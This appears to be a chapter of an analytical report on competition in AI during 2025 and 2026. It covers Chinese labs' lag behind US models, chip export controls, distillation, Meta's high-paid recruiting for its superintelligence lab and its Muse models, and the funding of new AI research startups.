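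Amodei's essay, which appeared later that week, does not pass the test. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He was certain that American companies would have the chips. He expected two rival AI powers if China could get them too, but thought the United States and its allies might gain a lasting lead if it couldn't. He therefore wanted stricter controls on chip exports to China, but he had argued for them a few weeks earlier, before R1, and Anthropic stood to gain if its competitors had fewer chips. The essay does not mention any release, budget or safety rule that Anthropic changed because of DeepSeek.

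Pressure from Chinese labs probably changed policy on open weights and may have changed prices. There was also a promise about release dates, but nobody has linked it to a release whose date changed.

### How far behind the Chinese labs are

The best Chinese model has often come from a different company than the previous best. In November 2025 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at that time. DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in the spring of 2026, GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) in June, and Kimi K3 in July. The phone maker Xiaomi has also released models, called MiMo. Gul contrasts America's three frontier champions with dozens of strong Chinese labs, so American companies would still face cheap competition if DeepSeek stopped work.

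Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models trail with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. For each day between 1 January and 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This is a generous definition of catching up, and the lag grew to six months when they required the open-weight model to score strictly higher. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for 2023 to October 2025, so by this measure the gap had widened slightly. The index covers open-weight models from any country, but Chinese labs made the strongest ones in 2026.

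Epoch AI warns that the true lag may be longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading labs don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. Z.ai, for example, placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it trailed Opus 4.8 on both public and private benchmarks, and by more on the private one. GLM-5.2 scored 75% to Opus 4.8's 87% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and 42% to 61% on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In April, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

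*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap on cyber tasks had narrowed. But the comparison does not include the large jumps that American labs made in April 2026, and AISI did not claim that open models would match those as quickly. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks.

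American commentators were much more excited about Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). A week later, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's calculation that the performance gap had shrunk from 9% in May to 6% in June. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), however, government testers found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest American models. These results are compatible, because a model can be excellent at building web pages, which many customers pay for, and still trail at harder tasks.

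By late 2026 the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47. It estimated that the lag could reach nine months. Artificial Analysis had just changed its tests in ways that lowered Chinese scores, so these scores probably exaggerate how much the gap grew. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* concluded that the gap had narrowed, but its evidence came from finance, where K3.1 Pro had beaten GPT-6 Astra on one research benchmark.

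### Why a close follower presses mainly on price

A lab that is several months behind can still win customers who don't need the best model available, if it charges less. In November 2026, developers paid $14 for a million tokens (fragments of words) of GPT-5.2's output and $0.60 for the same amount from DeepSeek, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. GPT-5.2 was almost a year old by then. Cost per finished task is a fairer measure, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. AISI compared pairs of models on this measure, using advertised prices and tasks that both models in a pair always solved. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28.

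Open weights make the low prices harder to reverse. Any cloud company with enough chips can run a published model and sell access to it, so a lab that raises its own price soon loses customers to companies hosting the same model. The lab can't withdraw the published model, but it can keep the next one closed, as Alibaba has shown. In August 2026 the company said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its strongest model, but three months later it offered a preview of Qwen4-Max only by subscription.

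At first, few American customers used Chinese models for serious work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reported that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic had built its revenue on. When OpenAI's models broke into the start-up Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Cloutier and colleagues also noticed that AI companies were resetting their customers' usage limits more often, which amounts to a price cut. But OpenAI and Anthropic were also competing with each other for the same programmers, so pressure from Chinese labs can explain only part of this change.

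Chinese labs put very little pressure on pay at American labs. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites research on 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at US institutions in 2025. Qian puts salaries at Chinese labs at roughly an eighth of those at American ones.

Price pressure could still push labs to release models sooner. A lab whose model has a good, cheap imitation can restore its margins by releasing a better one, and the closer the imitation, the sooner it needs to. This argument is reasonable, and it probably applies most to Anthropic's coding business. But a lab can also cut its prices, and a lab that wants to charge more than its American rivals would have the same reason to release a better model without any Chinese competition.

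### How long a leader could pause

The more serious reply is that a close follower limits how long a leader can pause without losing its lead. If a Chinese lab is four months behind and keeps working at the same speed, an American leader that pauses for three months has one month of its lead left. In September 2026 Amodei, by then calling for a slower pace, wrote that slowing down by more than the lead would let Chinese projects pull ahead. Qian, who quotes him, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. This limit doesn't affect a lab that never intended to pause, but it makes the measured lag matter even to a company that doesn't compete with DeepSeek for customers.

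The subtraction is too simple because it assumes that the Chinese labs' progress doesn't depend on the American labs. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has attributed K3's gains to changes in the model's design. If Anthropic is right, a pause by the American labs would also slow the Chinese ones, since they would have no better models to copy. They might still catch up with the last model released before the pause, but they would need their own research and compute to surpass it.

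American labs have reacted strongly to distillation. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, carries a Reuters report that better safeguards by OpenAI and Anthropic had helped delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5. The labs' reason for reacting and the rivals involved are documented, but as in the dispute over Cursor, the labs were protecting their models and did not visibly speed up.

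### Chips, and where export controls fail

Export controls are the main reason Chinese labs don't drive up the price of compute for American labs. The United States has barred sales of Nvidia's H100 to China since the chip came out. Nvidia sold China a modified version, the H800, until the government banned that too in October 2023. In January 2025, Nvidia could still sell China the H20, which is less efficient for training.

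Restricted chips got past the controls from the start. DeepSeek reportedly had a mixture of all three chips. Amodei inferred that any H100s had been smuggled in, while Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the rules. Amodei argued that smugglers could get a few tens of thousands of chips through, but that it would be very hard to hide purchases worth $10 billion or more.

Chinese labs also used the best chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. Moonshot and Alibaba rely on this more than most, the consultant Paul Triolo says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia that buys Nvidia chips to rent to Moonshot takes them from the same supply as one in Texas, so Chinese labs have competed for compute more than the export ban suggests. Tom's Hardware notes that Asian data centres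 had spare capacity after Washington tightened its rules on such rentals, which implies that Chinese customers had been using a good deal of their capacity.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large rentals of this kind. Some operators that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, and the department will decide case by case. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe. A person who knows its operations told Reuters that if the company lost all overseas compute, it could take a year or more between major models instead of six months, and Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. Anonymous sources with an interest in the rule may overstate its effects, but K2, K2.5 and K3 came out six months apart, so a delay would be easy to see.

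Chinese labs can also switch to domestic chips. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on its Ascend processors, and Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether these can sustain long training runs. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs about 2 quadrillion operations a second at low precision, according to Tom's Hardware, compared with up to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. Huawei would need many more chips to make up the difference.

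## Meta's superintelligence lab and the bidding for researchers, 2025 to 2026

### Why Meta rejoined the race

DeepSeek threatened Meta more directly than it threatened OpenAI or Anthropic. Developers had built on Meta's open-weight Llama models for years, and DeepSeek's R1 gave them a strong alternative on similar terms. Meta's next model, Llama 4, came out in April 2025 to a lukewarm reception. Nolan (2025), in *Meta’s $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff*, reports that Meta had lost several of its top AI researchers and was fighting the impression that it had fallen behind. She cites a report by the investment firm SignalFire that put Meta's staff retention at 64%. At Anthropic, 80% of employees hired at least two years earlier were still there.

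According to Lutz (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*, Meta started its hiring campaign because it needed to catch up with OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, especially after Llama 4. The article is weak evidence of how much DeepSeek mattered, because Lutz lists it third, quotes nobody at Meta about its role, and wrote the piece for Fortune from a first draft made partly with generative AI. The claim is still plausible, because DeepSeek had done well at the kind of model Meta was best at. If it is right, a Chinese lab helped bring a very rich American competitor back into the race, and so contributed to the pressure Meta then put on OpenAI.

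DeepSeek was probably one of several causes, and Meta might well have done the same without it. OpenAI and Google were also ahead of Meta, and Llama 4 would have looked weak beside their models alone. Meta also had reason to worry about its business. It sells advertising next to users' posts, and *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that AI-generated content could disrupt that business.

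In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, for a 49% stake. The deal was part of a plan to hire Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who became Meta's chief AI officer. He and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which combined Meta's research on large models with its AI products. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted a core team of about 50 people and recruited for it himself from a list of names.

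### How the offers worked

Top AI researchers earn much of their pay in shares, which usually vest (become the employee's own) in stages over four years. Anyone who leaves early loses the shares that have not yet vested. A researcher with millions of dollars in unvested OpenAI shares could therefore have reason to stay even if another company offered a higher salary.

Meta dealt with this by paying recruits for the shares they would forfeit. It also offered large cash bonuses and, in some cases, pay that was available much sooner than ordinary stock options, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, DeepLearning.AI's review of the year's hiring. The best-known figures, up to $300 million over four years with more than $100 million of it in the first, come from a Wired report whose opening appears in OODA Loop's *Here’s What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent*. Wired's sources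 said that the first year's stock vested immediately and that Meta had made at least ten very high offers to OpenAI staff. One of them declined an offer to become Meta's chief scientist.

Bloomberg, as summarised in *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, reported instead that Meta typically tied stock grants to performance and that they could take longer than four years to vest. Both reports may be accurate, since Meta negotiated with each recruit individually. The difference would affect how long recruits stay. A recruit whose first-year stock vests at once can leave after a year with more than $100 million, while one on the terms Bloomberg described would lose a good deal by leaving.

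Meta also spent money on the companies of some leaders it recruited. Besides investing $14.3 billion in Scale AI, it agreed to buy NFDG, the venture capital firm that Friedman ran with Daniel Gross. Gross had been chief executive of Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a startup co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Meta got assets in these deals, so the $14.3 billion was not just the price of hiring Wang. But Meta probably would not have bought half of a data supplier at that moment if Wang had not been coming with it.

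Startups also lost people to Meta. Andrew Tulloch had co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to Entrepreneur, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta offered him as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. He turned the offer down but joined Meta a few months later, possibly on different terms.

Meta hired Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's work on foundation models, with a pay package reportedly worth more than $200 million. Apple didn't try to match the offer. It paid nobody on that scale except its chief executive, Tim Cook.

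The top package averages $75 million a year, roughly 190 times the median pay of a Meta research scientist, which Lutz gives as about $400,000. It is also about sixty times what Facebook, as Meta was then called, had offered one of OpenAI's co-founders nine years earlier. Most of the people Zuckerberg called were quoted smaller sums. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, told Fortune that several of them had described a minimum of $2 million a year.

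### The $100 million signing bonus

In mid-June 2025, Sam Altman said on the podcast Uncapped that Meta had made "giant offers" to many people at OpenAI, with signing bonuses of $100 million and even higher yearly pay. He added that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, responded at a staff meeting the following week, and The Verge obtained his remarks. He said Altman was "just being dishonest" by suggesting that Meta was doing this for everybody. Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’* also reports his complaint that Altman was making counteroffers to the people Meta wanted. Siegler noticed that Bosworth's denial was narrower than it sounded. Bosworth said that a few leadership roles did command a premium, and that the $100 million was not a sign-on bonus but a mixture of "all these different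 things". He also called Altman's statement a lie, which the first published transcript left out.

Lucas Beyer, who was leaving OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta with two colleagues, denied the story in a post: "No, we did not get 100M sign-on, that's fake news" (Republic World, 2025). His denial covers only the three of them, not offers to more senior people.

The accounts are fairly consistent if Altman was right about the rough size of a few offers but wrong about their form. Wired's figure of more than $100 million was for everything a person would receive in the first year, including stock, and nobody has produced a contract with a $100 million signing bonus. Meta disputed even Wired's figure. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that such statements were false and that people had misrepresented the company's pay packages "all over the place".

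Both executives had reasons to distort what Meta was offering. If everyone at OpenAI believed $100 million was the going rate, a recruit whom Meta offered $10 million might feel insulted, and a colleague who left would look greedy. Bosworth was talking to Meta employees, nearly all of whom earned a tiny fraction of what the new arrivals did, and he needed them to believe the big packages were rare.

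### The reaction at OpenAI

On Friday 27 June Meta signed four OpenAI researchers, whom Gurman and Wagner (2025) named in *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* as Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi, Shengjia Zhao and Hongyu Ren. Yu had led OpenAI's work on perception, and Zhao had helped create ChatGPT. Nusca and Sternlicht (2025) judged in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort* that Altman's boast now appeared at least partly wrong.

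The next day Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote to the staff on Slack that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something" (Ngo, 2025, *'I’ll fight to keep every one of you'*). He said that he, Altman and other leaders were working around the clock to talk to people with offers. The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent* quotes the memo as saying they were also "recalibrating comp". Chen promised to fight to keep every employee but said he would not treat others unfairly to do so.

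This memo meets the test for racing pressure more clearly than anything OpenAI is known to have done about Colossus or DeepSeek. In it, a senior executive told his own staff that the company was changing its pay because a rival was hiring them away. The Wall Street Journal's *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* later reported that, to fend off recruiters, OpenAI had offered retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, more stock than competitors gave, and faster vesting for new employees.

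Faster vesting makes a job at OpenAI more attractive to someone choosing between offers, because the shares become theirs sooner. But it also weakens the incentive to stay. Employees who leave forfeit less stock, so hiring them away is cheaper for a company like Meta, which has less to replace. OpenAI apparently cared more about attracting new recruits than about retaining them.

Meta's recruiting cannot explain all of the increase in pay. OpenAI's stock-based compensation had already grown more than fivefold in 2024, to $4.4 billion, according to The Information. That was more than the company's revenue for the year. Nolan also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI had offered some researchers retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and equity packages above $20 million, to stop them joining Sutskever at SSI. OpenAI was thus already paying to keep researchers from leaving for an American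 startup before Meta's campaign made the problem worse and forced OpenAI to deal with it quickly.

By December Chen was giving a more cheerful account of Meta's recruiting. *Inside Silicon Valley's 'soup wars'* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he told the journalist Ashlee Vance on a podcast that Meta had gone after half of his direct reports and that all of them had refused. He said Zuckerberg had even cooked soup and brought it to researchers' homes. Chen had since started taking soup from a Korean restaurant to people he wanted to hire from Meta. He thought people stayed because they believed in OpenAI's research, and he had not heard even those with offers from Meta say that it would be the first to build artificial general intelligence.

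Chen's figure covers only his direct reports, who are few and whom he can do the most to keep. Meta's first hires included at least 16 scientists and engineers, ten of them from OpenAI. Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, also left for Meta. Cheng Lu, an OpenAI engineer, called the early departures a "huge loss" and wrote that he was disappointed in the leadership for not preventing them. He later deleted the post, but The Decoder's *Meta CTO confirms massive offers for top AI executives* (2025) preserves it.

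Evidence of pay rises at other labs is less specific. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) said that Zuckerberg had "dramatically reset the market", and DeepLearning.AI agreed that he had raised pay across the industry, but neither gives before-and-after figures for Google or Anthropic. Google DeepMind reportedly held some researchers to noncompete clauses of six to 12 months and paid their full salaries while they waited.

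Microsoft also hired more than 20 researchers and engineers from Google, and xAI hired over a dozen from Meta. Musk said he did so without "insane" offers, by promising that merit would count and that xAI's shares had more room to grow. All the companies in these accounts are American.

### What 50 top packages would cost

Meta could afford offers that shocked others because researchers' pay was small relative to its capital expenditure. If it had given every member of a 50-person team the top package of $300 million over four years, the total would have been $15 billion, or $3.75 billion a year. That is about 5% of Meta's capital expenditure in 2025, which was $72.2 billion, most of it on data centres and their equipment.

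The first year could cost more. If each person received $100 million that year, the total would be $5 billion, or about 7% of the same capital expenditure.

Meta's actual bill was almost certainly smaller. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* says Meta did not offer $300 million to any of the ten early recruits from OpenAI. Chen put Meta's whole talent budget at $10 billion, which would buy only 33 packages of that size. He was guessing at a competitor's finances, but his estimate suggests that the top offer was for a handful of people.

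Even at the full $3.75 billion, the spending could make sense for Meta, because a good research team finds ways to train a better model with the same chips. If those 50 people made the year's new equipment a little over 5% more useful, they would pay for themselves. They might fail to do that, and Llama 4 had just shown that large data centres do not guarantee a good model.

For OpenAI, a bill of $3.75 billion would have equalled about 85% of the stock it granted to all its employees in 2024. It therefore had to be selective about whom it matched and pay largely in its own shares, whose value depended on investors' continued confidence in the company. A lab in that position may feel that it has to show progress more often. High pay could hasten releases in this way, although Chen's memo, as reported, was about keeping people and did not bring any release forward.

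### Whether the bidding sped up research

When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Meta, OpenAI loses roughly what Meta gains. People in the industry told Roytburg that fewer than 1,000 researchers in the world could advance the frontier on their own. If so, Zuckerberg's 50-person team would have needed at least 5% of them, and higher pay could not increase their number within a year, though it may over a longer period by drawing physicists and mathematicians into AI.

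Moves between labs can still speed up research. A researcher who had to queue for chips at one lab may get plenty at another. Recruits also know which experiments failed at their old employer, so the new one need not repeat them. The recruits from OpenAI had worked on reasoning models, which Meta wanted to build. The hires very likely helped Meta catch up, and a stronger Meta could put more pressure on the leading labs. But there is no good way to separate the effect of the new researchers from that of the new data centres, and Meta would have trained a successor to Llama 4 without either.

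The campaign also took up a good deal of time at the labs that lost staff. OpenAI's leaders spent days persuading people to stay, and the company closed for a week that summer so that employees could "recharge". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button* interpreted the break as a retreat during the fight with Meta, which Altman had called "somewhat distasteful" in a message to staff. OpenAI may have just thought its employees were tired. Either way, closing for a week did not speed up its work. DeepMind's noncompete clauses slowed research more clearly, because the company paid skilled people to do none for up to a year.

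Andrew Tulloch decided to leave Meta in September 2026, after roughly a year there. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch had put off leaving until the company launched its new Muse assistant and models. Meta had reportedly once offered him a six-year contract.

Luke Metz moved from OpenAI to Meta in August 2026, as Fried (2026) reports in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*. He had earlier left OpenAI for Thinking Machines Lab and returned early in 2026. A researcher who changes labs loses some weeks of work and takes what they know to a competitor. After enough of these moves, the labs know much the same things, which makes it harder for any of them to keep a lead.

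In June 2026, Meta also hired the team of Virtue AI, a startup that had tested AI systems for security weaknesses for clients including OpenAI and Anthropic. The three founders and their staff had left by the beginning of October. Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, quotes Stone as saying that the arrangement "didn’t work out as planned". People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team* adds that he attributed this to different ways of working.

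The bidding moved researchers between labs and raised their pay, and it probably made Meta a stronger competitor. The evidence that it sped up the whole field is weak, and it may even have slowed OpenAI in the short term.

### The Muse models and Meta's spending

Meta Superintelligence Labs released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, about ten months after the Scale AI deal. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes it as a reasoning model that can work with text and images, use software tools and coordinate several AI agents. The company called it a first step.

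Less than three months later, on 2 July, Zuckerberg told employees that AI agents had not progressed as quickly as he had expected. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Tells Meta Employees AI Agents Are Advancing Slower Than Expected* calls this a rare admission from someone who had reorganised his company around the technology and planned to spend up to $145 billion on infrastructure that year. Zuckerberg had no obvious motive to say it, which makes it more believable than most executives' statements about their AI. The remark was about agents and doesn't show that AI progress had slowed generally, but it does suggest that a year of expensive hiring had not brought results as soon as he had expected.

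Muse Spark 1.1 arrived a week after his remark, with improvements aimed at agent tasks such as operating a computer. In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop. A Meta employee told Axios at the time that the company still felt behind the frontier labs. In September Meta released a personal assistant, also called Muse, which can shop, book tickets and make appointments. More than ten million people in the United States and Canada used it in the first six weeks. It needs so much computing power that Meta held back from launching it worldwide.

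On 12 October Meta introduced Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model". By his description, Meta took about 16 months from the Scale AI deal to reach the frontier, and Muse Spark had not reached it. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) claims state-of-the-art results on personal and professional tasks for agents. But the Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026) noted that outsiders had yet to confirm the company's claim to match ChatGPT and Claude at coding and at legal and financial questions.

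Three days later Meta returned to publishing large open-weight models. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) describes Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion at a time, so it costs less to run than its size suggests. Meta says the model is the most powerful open-weight model from an American company. That claim is limited, because the strongest open-weight models of 2026 had come from China. Meta is now trying to catch up in open-weight models, where DeepSeek had embarrassed it.

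Muse Ember, announced on 9 November, competes mainly on price. It is a small model for the repetitive parts of an agent's work, such as extracting data from documents. A million output tokens cost $0.50, compared with the $0.60 developers were paying DeepSeek that month. According to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026), Ember scored 36 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, level with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at 28. Haiku did better on one test of real engineering work, 34.9% to 27.2%. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) says Ember matches Haiku's best score on the index at about a third of the cost, though Meta estimated Ember's costs itself.

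A business that wants a cheap model can now get one from an American company that makes most of its money from other products. A ban on Chinese models would not protect OpenAI or Anthropic from this competitor. However, there is little evidence that either lab changed a price or release date because of Muse. Meta's clearest effect on its rivals is still the change in OpenAI's pay in the summer of 2025, before Meta's new lab had released anything.

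Meta's spending has kept rising. Its capital expenditure was $34.91 billion in the third quarter (Meta, 2026), nearly double the figure a year earlier (Gerut, 2026). The company expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026. The midpoint is almost twice what it spent in 2025, and the imaginary team of 50 would now add less than 3% to that total.

Meta's operations brought in $32.79 billion of cash during the quarter, $2.12 billion less than its capital expenditure. Advertising revenue no longer covers all of Meta's spending, although the company still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities. In October it announced a new class of non-voting shares, which should begin trading in January 2027. It plans to use them to raise money, buy companies and pay employees.

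## Well-funded research startups, 2024 to 2026

Meta could pay for its new lab largely out of advertising revenue. The researchers who left large companies to start their own labs had no such income, and most had nothing to sell, but investors gave them billions of dollars. Journalists use the term "neolabs" for these startups, which put research on AI models before products.

### How a lab with no product raises a billion dollars

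In the autumn of 2025 Ben Spector, a PhD student at Stanford, asked venture capital firms to fund a lab called Flapping Airplanes. According to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint, he had a new idea for training AI models and wanted to hire talented young researchers. He had no product in mind and no near-term plan to make money. In January 2026 the lab raised $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. It had 11 employees, one of them an 18-year-old still in high school.

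Famous founders raised much more. Yann LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to start AMI Labs, which raised over $1 billion in its seed round (a startup's first large investment). DT Next's *Meta’s former AI chief’s startup valued at $3.5 bn* reports that AMI was a month old and had 12 employees, which puts its $3.5 billion valuation at nearly $300 million per employee.

Investors can accept such prices even if they expect most of the labs to fail, as long as one of them might become the next OpenAI. Humans&, for example, raised $480 million at a valuation of $4.48 billion. An investor at that price breaks even on average if the lab has a 1% chance of one day being worth $448 billion and is otherwise worth nothing. In practice the chance has to be higher, because later funding rounds shrink early investors' share and because they could have earned money elsewhere. An investor who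 believes this particular team's chance is high enough can justify the price even if the lab has no product.

Investors are therefore paying partly for the founders' record and partly for a bet on a different method. Many top researchers think that models like ChatGPT and Claude have reached a dead end, though the leading labs dispute this. LeCun argues that language models don't plan ahead and can't understand the complexities of the real world because they learn only from digital data. If he is right, the incumbents' experience with such models would be worth much less. A fund that already owns shares in a conventional lab can buy into AMI as a hedge.

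Much of the money probably goes on renting computers. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to start Discovery Loop. According to 刘 (2026), in *只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*, he told an audience at Stanford that cloud computing now gives a small, well-funded team the kind of computing power that only companies like Google once had. Rzeczpospolita's *Wielka ucieczka z Big Tech. Start-upy przejmują najlepsze mózgi AI* reports that investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia increasingly back startups that can guarantee researchers thousands of Nvidia's newest chips.

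Investors may also hope to sell the team if the research fails, since large companies pay so much for researchers. This offers limited protection, because a company can hire the founders one at a time without buying the lab. Ashu Garg of the venture firm Foundation Capital expects the vast majority of startup labs to end up only slightly better than existing ones, in which case, he says, "you don't matter". Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) similarly argued that competing at the frontier takes huge amounts of compute, access to data and years of losses, which Google, Microsoft and Meta can manage more easily than a startup can.

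### How $23 billion compares with what the large companies spend

The Economist counted 29 startup labs founded over two years, which had raised a total of $23 billion. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites this count and reports that less than 35% of the labs (at most ten) had released a commercial offering. Slightly more than half had published code, often for research demonstrations.

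Radical Ventures' *the rise of the neolab* reports that more than 40 labs raised $40 billion over three years. The longer period may explain much of the difference from The Economist's figure, but Radical also co-led Discovery Loop's seed round and gains if such labs look like a large and promising group. The total also depends on which companies count as labs. Project Prometheus, a startup that raised $6.2 billion from Jeff Bezos and others, would alone make up more than a quarter of The Economist's figure.

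Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned roughly $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. The startup labs raised about $11.5 billion a year over two years, less than 2% of that amount. Meta alone spent about 50% more in one quarter than all 29 labs had raised.

The two sums measure different things, however. Capital expenditure pays for data centres and chips that last for years and also serve the companies' search, advertising and cloud businesses. The $23 billion is money the labs have received but not entirely spent, and it has to cover salaries as well as computers. The sums also overlap. When a startup rents chips from Google, the $725 billion includes what Google spent on the chips, and the $23 billion includes the money for the rent.

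The startups look much bigger when compared with what labs pay their staff. Their $23 billion is about five times OpenAI's 2024 stock compensation of $4.4 billion. They can't build as much as Google, but they can make competitive offers to a few hundred of its researchers. Their fundraising also leaves plenty of capital for OpenAI and Anthropic, since American AI startups of all kinds raised $222 billion in 2025 alone, according to the research firm PitchBook.

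### What the main American labs are building

The table shows the best-documented American startup labs. The funding figures for Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines come from Singh, and the figure for Ricursive comes from in.gr's *Στελέχη των Big Tech «φεύγουν» και ιδρύουν startups* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. The figure for Discovery Loop comes from Dean's *Our Seed Round* (2026). The others are Mint's figures from January 2026, and those labs may have raised more since.

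| Lab | Founders | Reported funding | Aim or product | Place in the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | $8 billion in all | A safe superintelligence | Aims at the frontier |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz, Andrew Tulloch and others | $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation | Tinker, a platform for customising AI models | Tools |
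| Ricursive Intelligence | Former researchers at large labs | $335 million | AI tools for designing chips | Tools |
| Humans& | Former researchers at large labs | $480 million at a $4.48 billion valuation | AI that helps people collaborate | Tools |
| Periodic Labs | Former researchers at large labs | $300 million | AI that automates scientific research | Tools |
| Reflection AI | Former researchers at large labs | $2 billion at an $8 billion valuation | An open-source model | Open weights |
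| Flapping Airplanes | Ben Spector, Asher Spector, Aidan Smith | $180 million at a $1.5 billion valuation | Training models with less data | Different method |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le, Oriol Vinyals | $1.2 billion | Automating research, first on AI itself | Different method |

SSI comes closest to being a frontier lab, because it has billions of dollars and says it will build superintelligence. Most of the others would have to change course to compete with OpenAI's best model. Tinker lets researchers and developers adapt models to their own needs, and Ricursive's tools could be as useful to Google as to any of its competitors. A strong open model from Reflection would compete first with DeepSeek, Kimi and Meta's Muse Spark Open.

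Former DeepMind researchers have started two more large labs. David Silver raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence. In spring 2026, Tim Rocktäschel was reportedly seeking up to $1 billion for Recursive Superintelligence, a different company from Ricursive.

### Safe Superintelligence's promise to avoid product pressure

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is a good test of whether a lab can stay out of the commercial race, because it promised to do so. In its founding statement of June 2024, SSI wrote that its singular focus meant no distraction by "management overhead or product cycles", and that its business model would insulate safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressures. Hetzner (2024) remarked that the founders had not made clear how they would pay the bills or earn a return for investors.

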